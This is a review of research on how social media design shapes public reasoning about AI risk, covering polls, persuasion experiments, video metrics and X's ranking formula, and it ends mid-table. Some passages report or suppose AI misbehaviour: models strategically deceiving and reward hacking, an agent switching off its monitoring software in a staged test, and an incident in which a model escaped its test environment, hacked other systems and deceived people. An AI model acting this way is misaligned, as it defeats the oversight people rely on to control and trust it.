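# Social media design and public reasoning about AI risk

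## What better public reasoning about AI risk would mean, and how it can be measured

AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes serious harm, from accidents and misuse to human extinction. Much of the public argument about it takes place on social media, where companies decide which posts users see and in what order, whether readers can attach corrections, and how votes and replies work. Researchers have tested many changes to these features, mostly on politics, health and climate, and only occasionally on AI. The question is whether any of these changes improves collective reasoning, which is the way a group gathers evidence, weighs arguments and forms beliefs. A group can agree completely and still reason badly, because the quality of its reasoning depends on accuracy, calibration and the standard of argument.

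AI is a harder subject for a platform than most because the largest claims about it concern events that have not happened, whereas a fact-checker can usually look up something like a vote count. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, concluded in February that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. It also reports that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are. The evidence for harms from AI-generated media is already robust, whereas the case for many future risks rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Governments are making decisions anyway, "under great uncertainty", as the United Nations (2026)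 put it when its scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July.

Even the studies that do exist are easy to misread. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, scored experiments on whether they measure what they intend to and whether the results carry over to other settings. It found emerging support for strategic deception by AI models and for reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Evidence on situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, remained highly contested. Overall, the review found "weak plausibility", which it attributes to immature testing methods and not to low risk. Someone could quote those two words on social media in good faith and leave readers thinking the risk is low. A fact-checker could confirm the quotation without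 resolving whether that is true.

### Five outcomes that studies often run together

Knowledge is the simplest outcome to measure because researchers can ask factual questions and count the right answers. On AI, they might ask what a model did in a reported incident, or whether the incident took place in a staged test.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely happen. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts that have come due, so nobody can score a single forecast of human extinction by 2100. A person's record on short-range questions about AI is only indirect evidence about how far to trust that forecast. Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. If 30% of a set of events happen, someone who answers "30%" every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't shown which events are more likely than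 others.

Concern is how worried people say they are about a problem, or how high they rank it. Their answers can't be scored as correct or incorrect. More concern is an improvement only if people were less worried than the evidence warrants, and experts disagree about how much worry the evidence on AI warrants.

Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each side from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer" and subtracting one rating from the other. A smaller gap may make people more willing to accept evidence from each other, but it does not make their beliefs about AI correct.

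Discussion quality describes an exchange rather than any one person in it. Human coders or language models rate posts for the reasons they give, the sources they cite and whether they respond to what the other person wrote. The number of comments is a poor measure of quality, as Twitter (now X) found around the 2020 US election. Habgood-Coote, in *Towards a Critical Social Epistemology of Social Media*, recounts how the company made its retweet button open a comment box to encourage more thoughtful sharing. Of the additional comments, 45% were a single word, and Twitter reversed the change that December.

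To compare effects across such different scales, researchers divide the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual answers spread. On a thermometer with an SD of 25 points, a very small effect of 0.03 SD is 0.75 points, and a moderate effect of 0.5 SD is 12.5 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.03 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 51st, and a shift of 0.5 SD moves that person to the 69th. Effects of equal size on different outcomes are still not interchangeable, so a 0.2 SD increase in concern is no substitute for a 0.2 SD increase in knowledge.

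People can become more concerned about AI risk while their understanding of it gets less accurate. Suppose a platform uses engagement ranking, which orders a feed by the clicks, likes, replies and viewing time it predicts for each post. Suppose also that clips of misbehaving AI systems do well under this ranking. One popular clip shows an AI agent switching off the software that monitors it, but omits that researchers had set up the situation as a test. Viewers become more worried, and when asked whether the agent was in ordinary use at the time, more of them than before answer incorrectly. Researchers who measured only concern would conclude that public awareness had improved.

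Commentary on real polls makes the same mistake. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) describes surveys that asked people to choose between two statements about AI. The share choosing the one about significant risks to their quality of life, through job loss, loss of privacy or abuse of data, rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. The organisation attributes the rise to people "becoming more informed", but the question measures only concern. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's trend figures (2026), the share of adults who felt they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in April 2025 and 45% in March 2026. The accompanying release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reported that use of AI had grown and views of it had become more negative. Self-rated knowledge is a weak measure, since people misjudge what they know, but these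 figures don't support the idea that learning drove the worry.

### What the public believes and posts about AI

Polls in February and September 2026 both found that most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research ran from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held that view in February, while 16% were not sure.

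These polls measure concern, but the question about pace doesn't distinguish between people who think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, electricity or extinction. It also doesn't measure people's forecasts, on which experts and the public also differ. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly", but this 22-point gap is a difference in opinion and doesn't measure dislike of the other party. AI does not yet seem to be identified with either party, as 39% of adults trust neither to handle it well, while 23% prefer the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. This is one reason to be cautious about applying results from studies of partisan politics to AI.

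People's posts are more mundane. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, gathered 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out about 575,000 that described harms from AI. The model sorted these into 12 categories, placing some posts in several. User frustration appeared in 45% of them, fabrications and other errors by AI in 16%, and psychological distress in 14%. About 41,000 posts, or 7%, expressed anxiety or existential distress, a category that includes both fear for one's career and fear of AI as a threat to humanity. About 8,900 posts described runaway actions by AI agents, and about 2,900 described AI-assisted malware and cyberattacks. Weapons development and the centralisation of power came up too rarely to have their own categories. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm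 to the person writing.

The researchers chose the communities with the highest proportions of posts about AI harms, so the figure of one post in ten does not apply to Reddit as a whole. In a manual check, the filter's precision was 0.70, meaning that three in ten of the posts it accepted did not describe an AI harm. That would put the true total nearer 400,000. A bigger problem for studying AI risk is that the filter counted a hypothetical harm only if the writer clearly expressed distress, so it would exclude a calm argument that AI could cause human extinction. The researchers also left out comments. Their collection therefore contains many complaints and worries but is a poor guide to how people argue.

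Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined content more closely, but only on health. They analysed 21,773 news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models, from December 2022 to December 2024. The tone was mostly positive, explanations of how the models generate text were rare, and TikTok and Reddit covered risks less than professional outlets did. The material is now two years old, but it suggests that, on health at least, the posts most likely to raise knowledge were scarce.

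### Norms for platforms, and why agreement is not truth

In *Building Epistemically Healthier Platforms*, Amico-Korby, Harrell and Danks set out what a platform should aim for by applying epistemic norms, or standards for how well something serves knowledge, to environments as well as people. Specific norms follow from an environment's purpose. A newsroom exists to find, check and pass on news, so one that cannot pass it on is a bad newsroom. General norms determine which purposes are acceptable. The three philosophers argue, for example, that an environment whose function is to deceive its occupants on a massive scale cannot be healthy, however efficiently it deceives them. Under their method, a designer identifies the platform's purpose, checks it against the general norms, imagines the ideal version for the people who will use it, chooses features that come close to that ideal, and then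 builds and tests the platform.

On platforms that carry informative videos, articles and podcasts, the ideal is that a person who knows something conveys it accurately and is believed by someone with good reason to trust them. Amico-Korby and colleagues argue that these platforms should therefore distinguish informative content from satire, performance and other content, and help users recognise experts, mainly by verifying credentials. They give platforms this responsibility because readers judge sources poorly on their own. In one study they cite, 3,446 high-school students were asked to evaluate websites, and 96% did not discover that a site offering "factual reports" on climate science had ties to the fossil fuel industry.

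Verified credentials would help readers tell a machine-learning researcher from someone posing as one, but would not help them choose between two real researchers who give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Skill at building AI systems also does not prove skill at forecasting their effects on society. A forecasting track record would be better evidence, though Amico-Korby and colleagues point out that track records take non-experts a long time to gather and that probabilistic claims are hard to score.

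Public agreement is not a good measure of success when experts disagree, because a group can agree on a wrong answer. Habgood-Coote illustrates this with a model drawn from the philosopher Kevin Zollman. A group votes on a factual question with two possible answers, and each member holds one private piece of evidence, all of it equally reliable. If members vote without seeing one another's votes, their errors tend to cancel, and the majority is more reliable than its average member, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. If they vote in turn and can see the earlier votes, then after two votes for the same answer, a third voter with contrary evidence does best to go along, and so does everyone after her. These later votes increase agreement without adding information, which is called an information cascade.

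A group can be less accurate when its members vote openly in turn than when they vote in secret. Suppose each voter has one piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time, and follows it when the evidence overall seems evenly balanced. Eleven people voting in secret reach the right majority about 92% of the time, compared with about 84% when they vote openly in turn. With 101 people, the secret vote is almost never wrong, but the open vote stays at about 84% because the first few voters settle the result. The open vote will still usually look like a strong consensus. Individuals also benefit from it, since a late voter who can see the earlier votes has an 84% chance of being right, instead of 70%.

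Real users exchange arguments as well as votes, so the effect is weaker among them than in the model. But visible like counts put people in a position similar to that of the later voters. The same worry applies to bridging, which favours content rated well by people who usually disagree. Bridging may screen out partisan abuse, but if two camps picked up the same early mistake, both will approve of content that repeats it. Habgood-Coote adds that average accuracy can rise while a minority's accuracy falls, so a study that reports only averages may miss that loss.

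### Four ways to test a design

Researchers rely on four kinds of study, and one small change can illustrate them all. A platform could add a line under clips of AI incidents to show whether the event happened in a staged test or in ordinary use.

In a randomized trial run with a platform, the company randomly assigns users to the normal feed or to one with the context line. This makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference in knowledge or concern comes from either the line or chance. The samples can be very large, which is necessary for detecting small effects. At the usual 5% significance threshold, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD requires about 63 people in each group; an effect of 0.03 SD requires about 17,400. The main weakness is dependence on the company, which decides what researchers may test and which data they see.

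Browser-extension trials avoid that dependence. Volunteers install a small program that alters the page after the platform has sent it, by adding the context line, hiding posts or reordering them. Researchers randomly assign the versions. The main weakness of these trials is their reach, because they recruit only people willing to install research software and usually cover only what those people see in a desktop browser, while much social media use happens in phone apps. Like most platform trials, they also change some users' feeds but leave the rest of the network as it was, so a trial on a few thousand viewers would not detect whether context lines eventually discourage people from making misleading clips.

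Researchers might use existing platform records to compare how far clips spread after receiving a context line with how far similar clips spread without one. This approach can cover millions of posts and can be used to study changes that reached a whole network at once. Its main weakness is that the lines are not assigned at random. Clips that receive one may be more popular or more plainly misleading, or may already be past their peak, in which case sharing would have fallen anyway. Matching clips on their earlier growth reduces the problem but cannot correct for differences missing from the records. The records also show what people shared or deleted, but seldom what they believed.

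In survey experiments, researchers ask people directly about their beliefs. Members of an online panel are randomly assigned to see a mock post with or without the context line, and they answer questions a few minutes later. The method is cheap and allows researchers to measure knowledge and concern in the same people. Its main weakness is that the setting is artificial. Participants are made to see a post they might have scrolled past in a feed, and their answers reveal little about what they will think in a month. Unless the effects of repeated exposure add up, an effect of 0.3 SD in a survey is better treated as an upper limit on the line's effect in a real feed than as a prediction of it.

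## What people come to believe after seeing arguments and videos about AI risk

Researchers have run only a handful of experiments on messages about AI risk itself. Most deal with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Several come from groups that campaign on AI, whose interest in which messages work shaped what they measured.

In 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read a news article or watched a video about it, and then answered again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos raised it more than articles did. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the material and how much came from being asked the same question twice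 by researchers who plainly cared about the answer. ChatGPT was also new at the time, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### How far a written argument moves people

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys experts on the future of AI, describes a similar poll with much smaller effects in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024). Katja Grace of AI Impacts and Nathan Young questioned about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power. Each then read one of eleven short texts, said whether they understood it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the chance again.

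Ten of the texts were arguments, which also appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. A typical one is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, and the systems will be capable enough to gain the power they need, so they will control the future at humanity's expense. The eleventh text was a control. Grace and Young labelled it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only an argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

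In the main round of Grace's poll, 65% of people kept their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. In a sample of 500, that is roughly 100 people moving up and 75 moving down. If a coin toss had decided each of those moves, a gap at least that wide would occur about 7% of the time. The genuine arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average, but the control text raised them more than two of the genuine arguments did and ranked third for being compelling, which makes the result look weaker still. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. Grace calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking.

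The way people entered their answers also affected their estimates. Some typed a figure, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice without remembering it. Button users gave lower estimates from the start. Young thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

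Buttons also distort the size of a change. A move from 6% to 24% doesn't register because both answers fall under the same button, but a move from 24% to 26% does. To average the answers, AI Impacts replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, the square root of the two ends multiplied together. This counts a move from the 1–5% button to the 5–25% button as about 9 points, whereas using midpoints would count it as 12. Such choices matter because the average effect is only 1.3 points.

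Of the 40 people who saw counterarguments listed under each argument, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged, often while calling the argument fairly compelling. A split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. But they tested the two versions in separate rounds, without randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not, so some other difference between the rounds could have contributed.

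People may have lowered their estimates because the counterarguments were good, in which case they were right to, or they may simply have gone along with whichever side spoke last. One reader suggested testing this by adding a reply under each counterargument. Formats with more back-and-forth, such as deliberative polls and conversations with chatbots, could also test it.

### An hour with one speaker at Harvard

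At a Harvard book event on March 11, 2026, the audience did hear replies to objections. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for 35 minutes. One objection he raised was that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions afterward.

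In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report an anonymous poll taken before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median rose from 50% to 70%.

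That jump exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers treated each answer as the midpoint of its range, so a median of 50% could only stay the same or move by at least 20 points. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

Most of the change in estimates came from people who knew less about the subject. Among the 15 who said they had heard a little about it, the average estimate rose by 12 points and nobody's fell. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. These groups had held similar views on arrival, so the event opened a gap between newcomers and experienced people. Two experts changing their minds is far too few to show that expertise makes people harder to persuade.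 People also rated their own familiarity with the subject.

Confidence also rose, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than becoming more uncertain. But overconfidence would also raise confidence ratings, and the largest increase, 0.8 points on a five-point scale, came from people who had known little about the subject an hour earlier.

The study has no control group, and its audience chose to attend an evening event about a book with that title. About 180 people attended, and forty answered only the first poll. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the matched sample would underrepresent them. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. For comparison, the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

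### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Some critics worry that talk of AI ending humanity draws attention away from harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. The 10,800 participants came from an online panel: 3,000 Americans in the first study, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

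The researchers randomly assigned people to read either five news headlines with their opening lines or none. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about AI's benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not tone. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

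Existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Under the distraction hypothesis, the headlines should also have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The rated impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale in the second study, but the drop was just short of significance after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. There was no such drop in the larger third study. The rated likelihood of immediate harms did not fall in either study. In every group of the third study, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

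This is the best-designed experiment on the subject, and it makes it hard to defend the simple hypothesis that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence on whether discussing extinction takes newspaper space, research money and legislators' time away from present problems, because those resources are limited, while a survey participant can rate both problems 9 out of 10. Participants also saw the headlines only once. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes made the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

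The effect on existential concern is also uncertain. The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. These are two different things, and the researchers came to suspect that the question mixed likelihood with impact. When the third study used a ten-point scale for this question, the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction.

### Which messages make people want to act

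Campaigners also want people to sign petitions and call their representatives, and messages about existential risk do badly at getting people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most and which was least likely to make the person act. A message scored above zero if people picked it as most likely more often than as least likely.

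Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second, while messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people did care about at least one kind of catastrophe.

Because the method makes people choose between messages, it can rank them but can't measure how strong any of them is. The scores could have looked the same whether all 18 messages had moved people deeply or none had. Participants also didn't have to take any action. In focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that messages about existential risk fail because people avoid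 reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have no personal experience to relate the risk to. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

Extinction also ranked last in a British trial from March 2026, but environmental harms ranked above jobs. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but this overall figure does not show which harm persuaded them to sign.

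Concern about AI also seems only loosely connected to support for policy. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 US adults forecasts that placed the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs but barely changed their support for retraining or a universal basic income.

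Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) found something similar in focus groups, where people backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The research firm held two rounds in July and August with liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to people who had dismissed it as conjecture.

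The groups were small and the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not fully explain the result. Most participants had never heard of the incident, so they did learn something. It is direct evidence that a model can break out and deceive people, but only weak evidence about extinction, and dial readings cannot show whether listeners distinguished between the two claims.

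### Counting the minutes people watch

Much of the money for reaching the public now goes to online video. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the campaign group ControlAI had drawn just over 8,000 views to its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with a creator had drawn 1.6 million. To compare such spending, Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a unit called the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

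Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length in minutes × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give the total time people spent watching. Qa is audience quality, set at 1 for a random person from the world's population and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. Qf is message fidelity, or how well an important point comes across, with the average video by the YouTuber Robert Miles set at 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator most wants to spread.

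*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence, had 507,000 views. If the average viewer watched a third of it, people spent 507,000 × 27 × ⅓ = 4,563,000 minutes on it. Suppose an evaluator sets Qa at 4, Qf at 0.5 and Qm at 0.8. Their product is 1.6, which gives about 7.3 million adjusted minutes. If the film cost $20,000, the amount of a prize it won, that is 365 adjusted minutes per dollar. A second evaluator who chooses 2, 0.3 and 0.5 gets 68. Abramovitch and Chen put good channels at about 150 to 300, so the film could look excellent to the first evaluator and poor to the second.

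Creators disputed even the supposedly objective figures. Abramovitch and Chen generally assumed that viewers watched 33% of a video when its creator had not supplied data. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and TikTok clips about AI, replied that the figure for his most viewed podcasts was 12%, and that the estimate of viewing time for his clips was too low by a factor of ten. Miles calculated that errors in the figures for his funding and viewing had led Abramovitch and Chen to understate his cost-effectiveness at least twelvefold.

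A more basic objection is that the formula measures only attention. One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Another pointed out that YouTube provides no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their beliefs. Others doubted that all minutes should count equally, since a person's first minute on a subject probably matters more than the hundredth.

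Abramovitch replied that viewing time is an imperfect proxy for engagement, and that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to government. He argued that longer videos are more likely to lead to these, and asked when anyone had last acted on a video less than a minute long. He also called the analysis a first pass. Chen thought it useful "to have some made-up numbers" as a starting point.

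In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) proposed directly counting the actions viewers take. For example, a video by the channel Siliconversations urged viewers to email their representatives and led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, a rate of 2.5%. A more polished collaboration between ControlAI and another channel had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, so its rate was below 0.15%. Trazzi concedes that counting emails would undervalue videos that lead someone into a career change that takes years.

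Neither measure has a term for accuracy. A misleading video can score very well on viewer-minutes, and better still on emails, if it delivers the evaluator's preferred message to influential people. Qf comes closest to measuring understanding, but the evaluator assigns it after watching the video, without asking viewers anything.

### Persuading people and informing them

Informing people means telling them something true and relevant that they did not know, which may move their beliefs in either direction, while persuading them means moving their beliefs in the direction the speaker wants. In the AI Impacts poll, for example, the worst-performing argument cited expert opinion and gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to human extinction. Before reading anything, participants had given an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%. As one reader noticed, someone who trusted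 the experts would often have had reason to lower their estimate. The poll would count that as a failure of persuasion, even though the person had learned what the experts thought and responded sensibly.

None of the main studies tested whether people understood AI risk better afterwards. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument, but did not check. The Harvard poll measured confidence. Hoes and Gilardi asked about belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues measured only which messages people preferred.

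People can change their opinions without learning anything. A commenter on Abramovitch and Chen's post, who makes interactive videos, offered one of his workshops as proof that video can measure learning. About 10% of participants compared the importance of AI to that of human evolution at the start, and about 40% did by the end. But that question has no agreed answer, so the result shows only that the workshop changed minds. His other example is more convincing because there is a correct way to do CPR. People who learned it from his interactive video did 29% better in a test six months later than people who had learned it face to face.

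Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, have registered a trial that comes closer, although it concerns jobs and has no results yet. They plan to randomly assign 1,500 people to watch a video about how technology replaces workers, how it makes workers more productive, or an unrelated economics topic. The unrelated video is a better control than no video because everyone spends time watching something educational. Participants will then take a comprehension check before answering questions about their expectations and policy. A similar trial on existential risk could ask participants what a survey of researchers found and what the strongest objection to the video's argument is, then ask again some weeks later.

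## How engagement-ranked feeds work and what they do to opinions

Researchers chose what people saw in the experiments on AI arguments and videos, but on a social platform a ranking system determines this, and most people leave it on its default setting. X was the first very large platform to publish its ranking code in much detail, so its feed is the easiest to follow step by step.

### From 1,700 posts to the top of the feed

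When someone opens X's "For You" feed, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traced the code X released in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest, which come from other accounts, by modelling the user's interests and past interactions. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and, in the 2025 code, anything more than 48 hours old.

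A model then predicts what the user will do with each post that remains, based on what they have liked, replied to and shared before. In the documentation for its May 2026 code, X (2026) lists 15 actions. They include liking, replying, reposting and lingering over a post, but also muting, blocking or reporting its author. The system multiplies the probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results:

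Score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p is the predicted probability of an action and w is the value the company assigns to it, which is negative for actions such as blocking. The system makes a few adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, and then sorts the posts from highest to lowest score.

Suppose two posts about the same AI safety test are competing for a place in one user's feed. The first explains what the test found and what it could not show. The second accuses the researchers of hiding a disaster. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are ones that X published in 2023, as listed in Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*

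| Action | Weight | Careful post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 6% |
| Repost | 1.0 | 3% | 4% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 4% |
| **Score** | | **0.215** | **0.610** |

This user is more likely to like the careful post, but the angry one scores nearly three times as high because one reply counts as much as 27 likes. In August 2026, X published a lower reply weight of 5.0. If the other two weights stayed the same, the angry post would still score higher, at 0.27 compared with 0.13.

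Negative feedback could reverse the order. If the user had a 1% chance of pressing "not interested" on the angry post, and pressing it had a hypothetical weight of −50, the post's score under the 2023 weights would fall to 0.11. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that negative feedback had a high weight in the published formula, so pressing the button is worth a user's time. It only helps if annoyed users press it instead of replying.

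Like the viewer-minute formula for AI videos, this one has no term for accuracy. It also scores each post independently of the others in the batch, so a good rebuttal gets no higher score when the claim it rebuts is about to appear in the same feed.

Li and Gao think the problem is that the score is a sum, so many likes and reposts, which take one click and little thought, can make up for few replies. Among tweets with the same total engagement, they found that replies made up 33% of engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility websites and 46% for tweets linking to credible ones. In their simulation of the 2023 algorithm, based on posts about the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility tweets relative to credible ones, and sometimes increased it. Holding a post back until the model predicted enough replies and quotes worked better.

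That remedy treats effort as a sign that a reply is thoughtful, but insults take effort too. The angry post in the table would clear the threshold more easily than the careful one.

Outsiders have had trouble checking any of this. In the 2025 code, every weight was set to zero and the real values were stored elsewhere, so Bekavac and Mayer could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes TechCrunch, the August 2026 release included the weights. But nobody outside the company can confirm that it runs the published code, and platforms change their weights often.

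The older code also boosted posts for a reason unrelated to their content. In 2023, X quadrupled the scores of posts from users who had paid for a blue checkmark when ranking them for those users' followers, and doubled the scores for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, although the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark status. Someone posing as an AI researcher can buy the same checkmark as a real one, so it is no substitute for the verified credentials that Amico-Korby and colleagues recommend.

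### What Twitter amplified, and whether users wanted it

An angry post can do well because the algorithm favours it or because people chose to follow angry accounts. To separate these causes, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two timelines for each of 806 American users of Twitter (now X). In February 2023, a browser extension saved the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

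The tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD, which is large for this kind of research. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 SD, after reading the tweets picked by the algorithm.

When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones they were shown, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 SD, but rated its political choices 0.18 SD lower than the timeline's political tweets. In Twitter's own tests, the algorithm had made people spend more time on the site, so at least for politics, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

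Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar mismatch on X. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and their colleagues surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, then scored the posts in their feeds against their answers. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people often engaging with posts that make them angry, which the algorithm counts as a sign that they want more.

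Milli and colleagues tested an obvious fix, ranking posts by what people say they want, on the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Such a feed might spare a reader worried about AI some abuse from sceptics, but also hide the sceptics' best arguments. However, with only about twenty tweets per person, the ranking may have had few polite tweets from opponents to promote.

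The study's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The study measured how they felt immediately after reading each tweet. To find out whether a feed changes opinions over time, researchers have to change people's feeds and measure their opinions weeks later.

### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on X users without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic feed or the chronological feed, which X offers as separate tabs. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 85% said they had mostly or always done so. The final sample was 4,965 people.

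Before the study, 3,759 of the participants (76%) had been using the algorithmic feed and 1,206 (24%) the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm off for the first group and on for the second.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
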